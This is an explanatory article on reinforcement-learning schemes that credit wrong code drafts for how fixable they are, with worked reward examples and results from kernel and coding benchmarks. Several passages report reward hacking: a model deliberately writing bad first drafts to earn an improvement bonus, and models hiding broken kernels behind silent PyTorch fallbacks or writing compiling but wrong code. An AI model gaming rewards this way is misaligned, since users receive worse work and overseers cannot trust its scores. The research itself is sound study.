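# Rewarding outputs for how fixable they are rather than how correct they are

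## Drafts, repairs and what gets rewarded

Fixability credit is a reward that a language model earns during reinforcement learning for a wrong draft that a later step corrected. A draft is a complete output, such as a program or a worked solution, that someone may still revise before using it. In reinforcement learning, a model produces outputs, receives a score for each, and becomes more likely to produce the kind that scored well. For code, the score usually comes from running tests, and *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (Masud, Wasi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than fifty papers, recommends tests as the main reward wherever they exist. But coding models usually run a program, read the error and try again, and test results for each version don't determine how much reward a failed first attempt deserves.

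Suppose a model is asked to write a function that returns the median of a list, and its draft sorts the list and returns the middle element. For the list 1, 2, 3, 4 the correct answer is 2.5 but the draft returns 3, so it fails the test. Given its code and the failure message, the model changes the function to average the two middle elements when the length is even. The new version passes, and it keeps nearly all of the draft. The draft could get no reward because it failed, the same reward as the final version because the repair succeeded, or something in between.

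The test suite in this example is the checker, which decides whether an output is correct. In other settings a proof checker, another model or a person does that job. The second attempt is a repair turn, a later step in which a repairer sees the draft, usually with feedback, and writes a new version. The repairer may be the same model, another model or a person. Fixability is the probability that a given repairer turns a given wrong draft into a correct output. It depends on the repairer as well as the draft, because one model may easily fix a bug that a weaker one can't.

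### From rewards to updates

In the loop that *Beyond Binary* (2026) describes, a policy receives a problem and writes a program. The policy is the model viewed as a rule that assigns probabilities to its possible next outputs. Running the program produces feedback. At each later turn, the policy writes another program, given the problem and all earlier programs and feedback. The episode stops when a program passes the tests or the turns run out.

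Each turn t can carry a reward rₜ, a number that scores it. The return is the total that training tries to raise, counted from that turn onwards:

Rₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

Here γ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward once for each turn of delay. A turn's return includes only its own reward when γ is 0, and includes later rewards in full when γ is 1. In the median example r₁ is 0 and r₂ is 1, so the draft's return is γ. A correctness reward depends only on whether the output passes the checker, so it would give the draft 0. Fixability credit is any additional return the draft gets because the repair worked.

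Much of the recent work turns rewards into learning through Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. For one prompt the model writes a group of outputs, 64 of them in that paper, and each gets a reward. The advantage of output i is its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r)

Every token of the output receives the same advantage. The update then makes the tokens of above-average outputs more likely and those of below-average outputs less likely, within limits on how far the policy can move at once. If two drafts out of eight are correct, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so the correct drafts get an advantage of +1.73 and the wrong ones get −0.58. If only one is correct, its advantage rises to +2.65. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that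 dividing by the standard deviation has the side effect of giving larger advantages to prompts on which nearly all answers are right or nearly all are wrong.

### Why anyone would pay a wrong draft

On a hard enough task, all eight drafts in the group fail. Every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing, even if one draft needed only a typo fixed and another was gibberish.

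Cheng, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *MusaCoder*, often encountered such all-failed groups while training models to write GPU kernels, the low-level programs that run on graphics processors. Many of the failures they list are mundane, such as a missing header file, a mismatched function signature or a mishandled data type. Baronio, Marsella and colleagues (2025), in *Kevin*, likewise complain that kernels one syntax fix away from working still earned 0. *MURPHY* (2025) argues that a failed program can also be useful, since the error may reveal the edge case that the next version has to handle.

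Suppose each of the eight failed drafts gets one repair turn, and three repairs pass. If each draft receives the same reward as its repair, the group contains three 1s and five 0s. The fixable drafts get an advantage of +1.29 and the others −0.77, so the model can learn from the group again. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) similarly describes repair methods as a way to recover a signal from failures that would otherwise offer little contrast. However, this signal trains the model to write more drafts like the three fixable ones, even though they were wrong.

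A grader can also tell failures apart without a repair turn, which takes less compute. *RLPF* (2026) grades a failed program by how far it got: −0.05 if the output contains no program, 0 if the program does not compile, 0.05 if it crashes, and 0.10 if it runs and prints a wrong answer. The median draft would earn 0.10. These grades are at best a rough guide to fixability, because a program that lacks one semicolon ranks below one that runs a hopeless algorithm to the end. A repair attempt tests fixability directly but requires another round of generation and checking.

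### Two probabilities

Let p be the probability that a first draft is correct, and q the probability that one repair turn succeeds when the draft is wrong. Then

final accuracy = p + (1 − p)q.

First-draft accuracy, p, is the share of tasks that the first output solves. Final accuracy is the share solved once the model has used its allowed repair turns, here just one.

In *FC-SWE*, Liufu, Hu and colleagues (2026) report all three quantities for a small model they trained to resolve issues in existing code repositories. On the 500 tasks in the SWE-bench Verified benchmark, the first draft succeeded 41.7% of the time and a repair turn fixed 19.0% of the failures. The formula gives 0.417 + 0.583 × 0.190 = 0.528, which matches the measured final accuracy of 52.8%.

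Policies that differ widely in how well they draft and repair can have the same final accuracy. A policy that gets a fraction p = 0.40 of its first drafts right and repairs a fraction q = 0.50 of the rest reaches 0.70, as does one with p = 0.25 and q = 0.60. The second policy writes far worse first drafts, but a reward that depends only on the final outcome cannot distinguish the two.

The formula also assumes that a checker stops the episode once a draft passes. Without one, a revision can make a correct answer wrong. Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, found that a Gemini model's accuracy on mathematics problems fell from 52.6% to 41.4% after they prompted it to look for mistakes.

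q can also overstate how much the draft and its error message helped, since a second attempt may succeed merely because it is another try. Liufu and colleagues tested this by letting the same policy start afresh after a failure, without the failed patch or the feedback. Their model solved 17.0% of the failures this way, against 19.0% with the feedback. A version they trained with plain GRPO, on independent attempts only, did better starting afresh (18.6%) than repairing (15.7%). So most of q in this experiment had little to do with the draft, and a scheme that credits a draft for every later success would mostly have rewarded the effect of trying again.

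### Ways of passing the reward back

*RLEF* (Gehring, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) uses a simple reward rule. Its Llama models had up to three attempts at a competitive programming problem. If an attempt failed the public tests, the model received the results and tried again. The task reward came only at the end, without discounting (γ = 1). It was +1 if the solution passed every test, including private tests the model never saw, and −1 if it failed any. A failed draft that led to a success therefore received the full +1. Training raised the larger model's solve rate with three attempts from 27.5% to 40.1% on the test set of CodeContests, a collection of competitive programming problems.

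A month earlier, Kumar and colleagues had tried a bonus for improving on a first answer. More elaborate designs followed in 2025. Baronio and colleagues passed discounted later scores back to earlier attempts, while *MURPHY* generated a tree of repairs from each failed draft and passed back the best or average result. Some work from 2026 is simpler. *COBALT* (2026) trains each turn greedily for its own reward, on the argument that a wrong program never prevents the next one from being right, and Liufu and colleagues score each attempt on its own test result. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) still tested a bonus in *MM-ReCoder*, using a model that takes a chart and writes code to redraw it.

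The table compares what a first draft earns under each rule. "Wrong, then repaired" is the median example, with r₁ = 0 and r₂ = 1. In the first four rows, the episode is assumed to end at the first success. In the last row, the model always takes a second turn, and η is a small positive number.

| Scheme | What the draft earns | Wrong, then repaired | Right at once | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
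| Each turn for itself | r₁ | 0 | 1 | *COBALT*; Liufu and colleagues |
| Final outcome for every turn | the last turn's reward | 1 | 1 | Gehring and colleagues |
| Discounted later rewards | r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + … | γ | 1 | Baronio and colleagues |
| Best later result | the largest of r₁, r₂, … | 1 | 1 | *MURPHY* |
| Bonus for improvement | r₂, plus η if r₂ > r₁ | 1 + η | 1 | Tang and colleagues |

Two of these rules reward the careful draft more than the repaired one, two reward them equally, and the bonus rewards the repaired one more. Equal rewards still favour the careful draft on average because repairs sometimes fail. A wrong draft has an expected reward of q, compared with 1 for a right one, so the margin is only 1 − q and shrinks as the repairer improves.

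### The worry about leaning on repair

Cheng and colleagues write that rewarding the last or the best turn directly would encourage weaker first drafts and heavy reliance on feedback to fix them. This concerns them because each extra turn requires another round of compiling, running and checking. The feedback may also be unavailable after training. Liufu and colleagues report a score of 52.8% when the model receives results from the benchmark's own tests between attempts, but a user who has no such tests and takes the first output gets 41.7%.

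The early evidence from code that models trained this way write worse drafts is mixed and weak. In initial experiments, Gehring and colleagues found that their models could start writing invalid code in turns before the last, so they added a penalty of 0.2 for any response without valid code. After the full training, the smaller of their two Llama 3.1 models solved fewer CodeContests problems when it had to answer without feedback (9.7%, down from 11.8%) but more when it could repair its code (16.0%, up from 10.5%). The larger model improved on both counts. The first attempts of both models produced fewer wrong outputs on the public tests than before, though more of those attempts ran out of time.

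Tang and colleagues report a much starker case. By their account, a bonus of only 0.1 for a second version that beat the first taught their model to write terrible first drafts on purpose. Only 64.5% of its first programs ran, compared with 91.8% for a model trained the same way without the bonus. After the repair turn the two models were almost level, at 96.0% and 95.2%, so the final results alone would have hidden the damage. The training without the bonus also rewarded both turns according to the final score, yet that model's first drafts stayed sound. It had nearly the opposite fault, submitting the same code twice in 46.9% of cases.

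## Discounted credit for later versions of a program

The discounted sum in the table above comes from Baronio and colleagues, who trained QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model, to write GPU kernels over several turns and called the result Kevin. In each task, the model received code in PyTorch, a standard machine-learning library, and had to write a custom kernel that computes the same result faster. They trained it on 180 problems from KernelBench, a benchmark of such tasks, and tested it on 100 problems it had not seen.

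A median function is finished once it is correct, but a correct kernel can usually be made faster. So the model kept revising after its first correct version, and every version got its own score. The value of a wrong or slow draft depended partly on the later versions the model produced from it.

### Scoring one kernel

The score of a correct kernel is

S = 0.3 + (running time of the PyTorch code ÷ running time of the kernel)

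and a wrong kernel scores 0. A correct kernel that runs at PyTorch's speed scores 1.3, one at half that speed scores 0.8, and one at three times the speed scores 3.3. The 0.3 came out of small trials. When correctness counted for 1, the model concentrated on correct kernels and explored faster ones less, and the reward levelled off and then fell. When correctness counted for nothing beyond the speedup, the reward also levelled off.

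Baronio and colleagues also tried giving credit for compiling or running. The model over-optimised for this credit and wrote kernels that compiled but weren't necessarily correct. In a run that trained only on single attempts, the reward stopped rising after about 50 steps. Baronio and colleagues blame this partly on the zero scores for nearly working kernels, and add that the correct kernels stayed slow because the model avoided risky designs. Credit from later turns could help with both problems, since a broken attempt at a fast design would earn some reward if the next version worked.

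Any such credit also depends on an accurate score. Some smaller models wrapped a broken kernel in an error handler that silently fell back on PyTorch. If that had counted as a success, the earlier drafts would have been rewarded too. The training setup therefore gave 0 to any response that used such tricks.

### Two backups

For each task, the model produced 16 trajectories of four turns. A trajectory is one run of attempts, in which each turn's context includes the earlier kernels, short summaries of the reasoning behind them and their test results. Each turn then became a separate training example, which needed its own reward. A rule that passes later rewards to earlier turns is usually called a backup.

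Baronio and colleagues first considered giving each turn only its own kernel's score. They rejected this because an early, poor kernel that led to a fast one would get no credit. They also rejected giving every turn the best score in the trajectory, which ignores what each turn contributed. Suppose the third kernel is correct and the fourth breaks because the model tried something more aggressive. The fourth turn did not contribute to the best score, so they would have had to discard it, along with the computation that went into it. Using the last kernel's score would be worse here, because the good third kernel would get no credit.

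Their compromise discounts later scores. One version is the discounted sum from the previous section, with each kernel's score as its turn's reward r. The other is a discounted maximum:

Rₜ = the largest of rₜ, γrₜ₊₁, γ²rₜ₊₂, …

The sum favours a series of good kernels, while the maximum favours one very fast kernel. The final Kevin run used the sum with γ = 0.4, which gives little weight to kernels written more than two or three turns later.

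In one of the paper's example trajectories, the first kernel ran at 1.06 times PyTorch's speed, the second failed to compile, and the third worked but ran at only 0.61 times. The fourth reached 1.19 times, the next two turns made no measurable difference, and the seventh reached 1.93 times. Under the training formula, the seventh kernel would add only 0.01 to the first turn's return, compared with 0.58 if γ were 0.8. The turn that failed to compile would earn about 0.76, nearly half of it from the third kernel, which was slower than the first. A failed turn therefore gets credit for later kernels that work, even when the failure set the work back.

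### When the wrong kernel earns more

With the sum and γ = 0.4, a wrong draft can earn more than a correct one. For example, in one two-turn trajectory, both kernels are correct and run at half the baseline speed, so each scores 0.8. In another, the draft is wrong and the next kernel runs at three times the baseline speed, scoring 3.3. The correct draft earns 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 1.12, and the wrong one earns 0.4 × 3.3 = 1.32.

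| Backup | Correct but slow draft | Wrong draft, then a fast kernel |
|---|---|---|
| Own score only | 0.80 | 0 |
| Sum, γ = 0.4 | 1.12 | 1.32 |
| Sum, γ = 0.8 | 1.44 | 2.64 |
| Maximum, γ = 0.4 | 0.80 | 1.32 |
| Maximum, γ = 0.8 | 0.80 | 2.64 |
| Best score for every turn | 0.80 | 3.30 |

A wrong draft can earn more than a correct one because speedup has no upper limit. With γ = 0.4, a correct draft that scores S earns 1.4S if its successor also scores S, so a wrong draft earns more whenever its successor scores above 3.5S. If the correct draft and its successor both match PyTorch's speed, the wrong draft earns more when its successor is more than 4.25 times as fast as PyTorch.

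However, the two drafts in this example lead to different second kernels. If the correct draft had also led to the kernel at three times the baseline speed, it would have earned 0.8 + 1.32 = 2.12 under the sum. A wrong draft can earn more than a correct one under the sum only if it leads to a better kernel, as a broken attempt at a more ambitious design might. Under the maximum, both drafts would have earned 1.32, so the correct one would have gained nothing from being correct.

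Someone who can wait for the second version would want the fast kernel anyway. The preference is harmful if people use the first version, or if the model learns to break drafts it could have written correctly.

### What the ablation found

Baronio and colleagues trained models with the sum and maximum backups, each at γ = 0.4 and γ = 0.8, then tested each model with 16 trajectories of eight turns. The sum with γ = 0.4 gained most from the extra turns and performed best overall, though its first-turn kernels were slower and less often correct. With fewer turns, the maximum with γ = 0.8 did better.

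First turns were weaker with γ = 0.4 than with γ = 0.8, although γ = 0.4 passes back less credit from later turns. If later credit weakened the first drafts, the opposite should have happened. A better test would include a model that learned from each kernel's own score over the same turns. Baronio and colleagues say they explored that rule early on, but they give no first-turn results for it.

### The comparison with single-attempt training

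They did compare Kevin with the model trained on single attempts. Every test below allowed 128 kernels per task, and a task counted as solved if at least one of them was correct. Speedup is measured for the fastest correct kernel on each task, then averaged over all tasks, with unsolved tasks counted as 0.

| Model | Solved, 16 × 8 turns | Speedup, 16 × 8 turns | Solved, 128 single attempts | Speedup, 128 single attempts |
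|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-turn training (Kevin) | 82% | 1.10x | 76% | 0.65x |
| Single-attempt training | 82% | 0.85x | 73% | 0.70x |
| QwQ-32B before training | 56% | 0.53x | 54% | 0.42x |

With eight turns, the two trained models solved equally many tasks, and Kevin's kernels were faster. The single-attempt results are better evidence about drafts, but they are mixed. If credit for later versions had taught Kevin to write broken drafts, it should have solved fewer tasks without repair, but it solved three more out of 100. Its kernels were slower, though, averaging about 0.86x on solved tasks against 0.96x for the other model, when the speedup is divided by the share of tasks solved. Kevin may have learned to get a kernel working first and make it faster later, which is nearly the opposite of risking a broken draft to try something ambitious.

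Neither 76% nor 73% measures first-draft accuracy, though, because a model that gets a task right on only 5% of its attempts will almost certainly solve it at least once in 128. Kevin's typical draft could therefore have become worse without much effect on these figures. The training runs also differed in more than the backup, since Kevin learned from 64 kernels per task at each step instead of 16, and its responses could be longer in the later steps.

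These results come from one base model trained for at most 80 gradient steps. Longer training tended to produce repetitive nonsense, starting in the last turn and spreading to earlier ones. Baronio and colleagues lacked the compute to vary the number of turns in training. If a habit of writing poor drafts takes hundreds of steps to develop, it would not have appeared in these runs.

### Later work that kept the sum

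*Dr. Kernel* (2026) provides the best evidence that credit for later versions can improve drafts. Liu, Xu and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model to write kernels in Triton, a Python-like language for GPU programming, with up to three turns per task. They kept the discounted sum but set γ to 1, so later scores counted in full. A correct kernel scored 1 plus its speedup, which they capped at 3.

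Multi-turn training improved even the first turn compared with training on single attempts. With γ set to 0, so that each turn learned only from its own score, first-turn performance fell substantially. Performance here is the share of kernels that were both correct and at least as fast as PyTorch, so the first drafts improved by a standard that doesn't measure how fixable they were.

The cap doesn't explain why the model's drafts got better, because a wrong draft can still earn more than a correct one. In the example above, the correct but slow draft would earn 1.5 + 1.5 = 3 under their rule, and the wrong one would earn 4. The drafts probably improved because correct drafts usually make better starting points and also earn their own score in the sum. Cases where a wrong draft leads to a much faster kernel may be too rare to matter.

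Liu and colleagues explain the gain by noting that every later version builds on the first, so credit for later versions rewards a good foundation. That explains why drafts would become easier to improve. It is less clear why the drafts themselves would be better, since γ = 0 trains the first turn directly on its own correctness and speed. They also chose each model's checkpoint by its third-turn results, and its first turn may have been best at a different checkpoint. Still, the experiment tests credit for later versions directly, and its result goes against the worry about drafts.

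Liu and colleagues also changed how returns become advantages. Kevin's training pooled returns from all the turns for a task, although returns from early turns include more later scores. Four equally good kernels in a row would have returns of 1.62, 1.56, 1.40 and 1.00 times their score. This offset doesn't depend on what the model wrote, so it cancels out on average, but it makes the updates noisier. Liu and colleagues compare each kernel's return only with the average of the others from the same turn. If one of four attempts has a return of 4 and the rest have 0, its advantage is 4, whereas including its own return in the average would reduce it to 3, so rare successes count for more. *daVinci-kernel* (2026) uses the same setup for its policy training.

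### Limits on the speed reward

Other groups also stopped using raw speedup, mainly because a few very fast kernels or faulty timings can dominate training. Dai, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *CUDA Agent*, replaced it with four levels: −1 for a wrong kernel, 1 for a correct one, 2 if it clearly beats ordinary PyTorch, and 3 if it also beats PyTorch's own compiler. Each trajectory gets one such reward, and a learned value function helps spread the credit over up to 150 turns. With these levels, 96.8% of the final kernels were faster than the compiler's, compared with 60.4% with raw speedup. This is strong evidence for bounding the reward, but Dai and colleagues evaluated the best kernel in each trajectory, so the results don't measure the quality of first drafts.

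In *Multi-turn RL with Structural and Performance Aware Rewards for CUDA Kernel Generation*, Mahmud, Ahmed and Jannesari (2026) use the logarithm of the speedup in the reward, so each doubling adds one point, up to a speedup of 16. They allow up to five refinement turns, but the reward they describe is based on each candidate's own results and gives no credit for later candidates.

Bounding the score makes it harder for a wrong draft to receive more credit than a correct one, but how much harder depends on γ and on the gap between the lowest and highest scores for correct kernels. If every correct kernel scored between 0.9 and 1.3, a wrong draft followed by one repair could receive at most 0.52 under the sum with γ = 0.4, less than any correct draft. With γ = 1, it could receive up to 1.3. The slowest correct kernel would score only 0.9 on its own, though it would also receive credit from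 its successor.

### Replacing the backup

Li, Chen and Tang (2026), in *LEAP*, rank trajectories by how soon they succeed. A success on the first turn beats one on the second, and any success beats failure. With at most two turns, a repaired trajectory's reward is

(number that failed − number right at once) ÷ (group size − 1).

In a group of eight trajectories where five are correct on the first attempt, two are repaired and one fails, each repaired trajectory gets −0.57. If one is correct on the first attempt, two are repaired and five fail, each repaired trajectory gets +0.57. A wrong but fixable draft therefore gets credit on hard tasks and a penalty on easy ones. When the reward is positive, a discount also makes the draft's reward smaller than the repair's. The best version of the method allows repair turns only on tasks where at least half the first attempts fail, so that the model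 doesn't rely on repair for easy tasks. Cheng and colleagues go further and tie the whole trajectory's reward to the first turn's score.

Li and colleagues write that rewarding every turn with the final outcome greatly lowers early pass rates, but their results don't show this. On KernelBench, standard GRPO solved 66.0% of tasks at the first attempt, the *MURPHY* method 67.6%, the *Dr. Kernel* method 68.4% and LEAP 70.0%. Ordinary multi-turn GRPO, without the ranks, also reached 70.0% and fell behind LEAP only after repair, at 79.2% against 80.8%. The gap between 66.0% and 70.0% is ten tasks out of 250, which is too small to conclude that multi-turn training improves first attempts, but there is no sign that it makes them worse.

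Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Compaction-Aware Reinforcement Learning For Ascend Triton Kernel Generation*, reward progress directly. Their model writes kernels for Huawei's Ascend processors over long runs. When the history grows too long, the model condenses it into a summary, and these summaries divide the run into segments. Half of a segment's reward is the final kernel's score, and the other half is the change in score between the segment's start and end. If one segment breaks a working kernel and the next restores it, the first loses as much progress credit as the second gains.

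This rule reverses the order in the earlier example if a segment boundary falls between the two versions. Under their scoring, a correct kernel scores 1.00 at half the baseline speed and 1.30 at twice the baseline speed or more, while a kernel that compiles but fails every test scores 0.17. The correct but slow draft would then earn 0.5 × 1.00 + 0.5 × 1.00 = 1.00, and the wrong draft would earn 0.5 × 1.30 + 0.5 × 0.17 = 0.735. If both versions fall within one segment, they receive the same reward.

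The full method solved 73 of the 100 easiest KernelBench tasks, while GRPO with a single final reward solved 66. On the next level, the full method solved 35 and GRPO solved 19. Zhou and colleagues also changed how the model handles long histories, so the reward may account for only part of the gain. Because they counted success at the end of a run, it's unclear whether first drafts improved.

*Kernel-Smith* (Du, Ge and colleagues, 2026) gives a version no credit for later ones. The model is shown an existing kernel and rewarded for how much faster its own version runs. Rewarding improvement like this could lead a model to write a bad first version, as it did in Tang and colleagues' chart experiment. Here the starting kernels come from earlier runs of a different model, Gemini 3.0 Pro, so the model in training can't make its task easier that way. Du and colleagues found that training only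 on the first step, from PyTorch to a first kernel, worked poorly because it left too little to learn about speed. Training on every step let the model copy good kernels from its prompts. Training on the steps with the largest gains worked best, which suits a model meant to improve existing kernels.

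## Passing the best or the average repair back to a failed draft

Baronio and colleagues followed each kernel with a single chain of revisions, so one lucky or unlucky repair could decide how much credit a draft received. *MURPHY*, which researchers at AWS AI Labs first posted in November 2025 and revised in 2026, tries several repairs of the same failed program. This gives a better estimate of how fixable the draft is, but the training code still has to turn the repairs' scores into a single reward. It can use the best score or the average, and that choice determines whether a wrong draft can earn as much as a correct one.

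### Growing the tree

Most of the experiments use two turns. For each problem, training goes through these steps:

1. The model writes eight programs. A test suite scores each by the share of tests it passes, so rewards run from 0 to 1.
2. Programs that pass every test stop there.
3. Each failed program goes into a new prompt with the original problem and the test feedback, which includes error messages and the program's output on the tests it failed.
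4. The model writes eight repairs for each of these prompts, and the test suite scores them too.
5. The repairs' rewards pass up the tree to the draft they came from.
6. GRPO compares the programs within each group and updates the model.

A group consists of programs that share a prompt. The eight drafts form one group, and the eight repairs of each failed draft form their own group. A repair is therefore compared only with other repairs of the same draft, so it gains no advantage from starting with a better draft.

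If every draft fails, the tree holds 8 + 64 = 72 programs. With more turns, failed repairs also get repairs, and rewards pass back one turn at a time, starting from the last turn.

### Best repair or average repair

Let r be the failed draft's own reward and c₁, c₂, … the rewards of its repairs. The Max Reward Strategy (MARS) replaces r with

r′ = the largest of r, c₁, c₂, …

The Mean Reward Strategy (MERS) replaces it with

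r′ = (r + γ × mean of c₁, c₂, …) ÷ (S − s + 1)

where S is the number of turns and s is the draft's own turn. A correct draft keeps its reward of 1 under both rules.

With two turns, the divisor for a failed first draft is 2. If γ is 1 and every repair works, a draft that passes no tests scores 0.5 under MERS, and one that passes 90% of the tests scores 0.95. A wrong draft therefore always scores lower than a correct one under MERS, while under MARS a single successful repair is enough for it to score the same.

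Here is a smaller tree, with four drafts and four repairs of each failed one:

| Draft | Own reward | Rewards of its repairs | MARS | MERS, γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | none needed | 1 | 1 |
| B | 0 | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1 | 0.125 |
| C | 0 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| D | 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

If GRPO used only the drafts' own rewards, A would get an advantage of +1.51, D +0.30, and B and C −0.90 each. Under MARS, A, B and C each get +0.58 and D gets −1.73. MARS therefore makes the model more likely to write programs like B, which fails every test and isn't fixed by three of its four repairs, and less likely to write programs like D, which is half right. Under MERS, only A has a positive advantage (+1.51), while C and D each get −0.10 and B gets −1.31.

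If one of D's repairs had also worked, all four drafts would score 1 under MARS. Every advantage would be zero, so the model would learn nothing from its drafts, even though A was correct. Repair credit is meant to provide a training signal when every draft in a group fails, but taking the maximum can also remove the signal from groups in which some drafts succeed.

### More repairs, more credit

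The maximum also depends on how many repairs the training run samples. If each repair of a draft succeeds with probability q, the chance that at least one of G repairs succeeds is 1 − (1 − q)^G. With q = 10% and eight repairs, that chance is 1 − 0.9⁸ ≈ 57%.

| Success rate of one repair | 1 repair | 4 repairs | 8 repairs | 16 repairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 19% | 34% | 56% |
| 10% | 10% | 34% | 57% | 81% |
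| 30% | 30% | 76% | 94% | over 99% |
| 60% | 60% | 97% | over 99% | over 99% |

Under MARS, an unchanged draft can become more valuable just because more repairs are sampled. The expected average stays at 10% however many are sampled, and extra repairs only make the estimate less noisy.

A user who asks for one repair of the 10% draft gets a working program 10% of the time, or 19% of the time with two repairs in a row at the same success rate. Training with MARS gives that draft the full reward 57% of the time. The maximum also gives nearly the same average reward to drafts that one repair fixes 30% and 60% of the time, so it mostly rewards a draft for being fixable at all.

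A third turn makes this worse. Each first draft could then have up to 8 + 64 = 72 descendants. If the 10% success rate held throughout, the chance of at least one success among 72 would be above 99.9%, so almost any failed draft would score the same as a correct one.

### The results

The experiments trained Qwen3-1.7B, Qwen3-4B and the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2 on 1,000 problems from KodCode, a synthetic set of programming problems with tests. At evaluation, a model that failed the visible tests reflected on what went wrong and tried again, for up to three attempts in total. The final program counted as correct if it passed hidden tests, and the one-turn score is the share of first drafts that passed them.

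The main baseline in the latest revision is GRPO-MT, a plain multi-turn version of GRPO. It samples 72 drafts, gives each failed draft one repair, and rewards every turn based on the final outcome. Earlier versions also included ordinary GRPO, which trains on single attempts without repairs. The table combines results from these versions. HumanEval and MBPP are collections of short Python problems, and all scores are percentages.

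| Model | Training | HumanEval, one turn | HumanEval, three turns | MBPP, one turn | MBPP, three turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | none | 74.19 | 80.07 | 43.47 | 53.93 |
| | single-attempt GRPO | 77.42 | 82.11 | 45.93 | 57.20 |
| | GRPO-MT | 70.33 | 82.11 | 46.00 | 58.53 |
| | MURPHY, MARS | 79.67 | 86.58 | 44.73 | 62.00 |
| Qwen3-4B | none | 90.04 | 93.49 | 52.13 | 70.93 |
| | single-attempt GRPO | 88.61 | 94.71 | 51.73 | 72.87 |
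| | GRPO-MT | 89.00 | 93.80 | 51.50 | 71.40 |
| | MURPHY, MARS | 92.48 | 95.73 | 53.33 | 73.33 |
| OLMo-2 7B | none | 37.20 | 46.04 | 19.90 | 29.60 |
| | single-attempt GRPO | 41.26 | 43.70 | 32.87 | 35.80 |
| | GRPO-MT | 39.02 | 41.87 | 28.33 | 33.60 |
| | MURPHY, MARS | 45.53 | 52.24 | 29.33 | 39.67 |

MURPHY has the best three-turn score in every block, but the first-draft results are mixed. On Qwen3-1.7B, GRPO-MT lowers the one-turn HumanEval score from 74.19 to 70.33, while MURPHY raises it to 79.67. On MBPP, GRPO-MT has the higher one-turn score, 46.00 against MURPHY's 44.73.

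On HumanEval, GRPO-MT seems to make the trade that critics of repair credit worry about, with worse first drafts offset by more successful repair. Single-attempt GRPO and GRPO-MT both finish at 82.11% after three turns, but GRPO's first drafts are right 77.42% of the time, compared with 70.33% for GRPO-MT. However, HumanEval has only 164 problems, so the gap is about twelve problems, and on MBPP the two models' first drafts are practically equal in accuracy.

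HumanEval scores can also drop without repair credit. In *Multi-Turn Code Generation Through Single-Step Rewards*, Jain, Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues (2025) trained μCode on single-step rewards, and it scored slightly below the untrained model on the first turn for all three base models.

On HumanEval, every model wrote better first drafts when trained with MURPHY than with GRPO-MT. If the amount of credit were making the drafts worse, the opposite should have happened, because a failed draft can earn credit from eight repairs under MARS but only one in GRPO-MT. But the two methods also differ in how many drafts they sample and which programs they compare, and either difference could matter more than the credit.

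On LiveCodeBench-v6, a harder set of programming problems, both methods raised Qwen3-1.7B's overall one-turn score, from 32.54 for the untrained model to 34.32 with GRPO-MT and 37.41 with MURPHY. After three turns, the untrained model scored 38.52, GRPO-MT 41.05 and MURPHY 45.35. For Qwen3-4B on the hardest problems, MURPHY's lead over the untrained model grew from 3.6 points after one turn to 5.1 after three.

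### First drafts with and without repair credit

The latest revision leaves out single-attempt GRPO, so its tables can't show whether repair credit lowers first-draft accuracy. They show that MURPHY's first drafts are usually better than an untrained model's, but any reasonable training on coding problems might achieve that. The earlier versions allow a closer comparison, in which the effect depends on the benchmark.

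On HumanEval, MURPHY beat single-attempt GRPO on the first turn by 2 to 4 points with all three models. On MBPP, it lost by 1.2 points with Qwen3-1.7B and 3.5 with OLMo-2, and won by 1.6 with Qwen3-4B. The workshop version of *MURPHY* also trained OLMo-2 using single-attempt GRPO with eight drafts per problem instead of 72. The resulting one-turn scores, 45.12 on HumanEval and 28.53 on MBPP, were almost the same as MURPHY's. For OLMo-2, reducing the number of drafts therefore changed GRPO's one-turn scores about as much as switching to MURPHY did.

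The February 2026 revision adds a test on Aider Polyglot, a code-editing benchmark that allows two attempts and is quite unlike the training problems. Training Qwen3-4B with MURPHY rather than single-attempt GRPO raised the share of problems solved on the first attempt from 8.0% to 10.9%, and the share solved within two attempts from 17.8% to 21.6%.

With more training data, however, MURPHY led to weaker first drafts than single-attempt GRPO. In the same revision, when Qwen3-1.7B was trained on 3,000 or 4,000 problems, its first drafts scored 0.6 to 1.9 points lower with MURPHY than with GRPO across HumanEval and MBPP, but its results after three attempts were 4.1 to 8.7 points higher. With 2,000 problems, MURPHY had scored higher on both measures. Better repair with slightly weaker drafts would fit the idea that repair credit shifts the model's learning towards repair. But the losses are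 small, and on HumanEval they are within the spread between repeated evaluations.

They may also have a more ordinary explanation. When all drafts fail, MURPHY's tree contains 72 programs, of which eight are first drafts and 64 are repairs. Single-attempt GRPO generates 72 first drafts. A model that practises drafting up to nine times as much may draft a little better, whatever credit the failed drafts receive. Separating the two explanations would require a run that grows the same tree but rewards each draft only for its own tests, and none of the *MURPHY* tables include such a run.

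The reported spreads are also narrower than the real uncertainty. In the workshop version, they come from evaluating each trained model three times, so they leave out the variation between training runs.

### MARS against MERS

If full credit for wrong drafts makes first drafts worse, MARS should make them worse than MERS does. The scores below compare the two methods on two models, with first-turn scores followed by three-turn scores in brackets. Earlier versions of the paper used BigCodeBench-Hard, a more difficult benchmark.

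| Model | Backup | HumanEval | MBPP | BigCodeBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | MARS | 79.67 (86.58) | 44.73 (62.00) | 6.98 (20.25) |
| | MERS, γ = 0.9 | 78.66 (84.76) | 46.53 (60.53) | 10.81 (22.52) |
| | MERS, γ = 1 | 78.46 (85.57) | 45.07 (60.93) | 9.46 (20.27) |
| OLMo-2 7B | MARS | 45.53 (52.24) | 29.33 (39.67) | 1.80 (3.38) |
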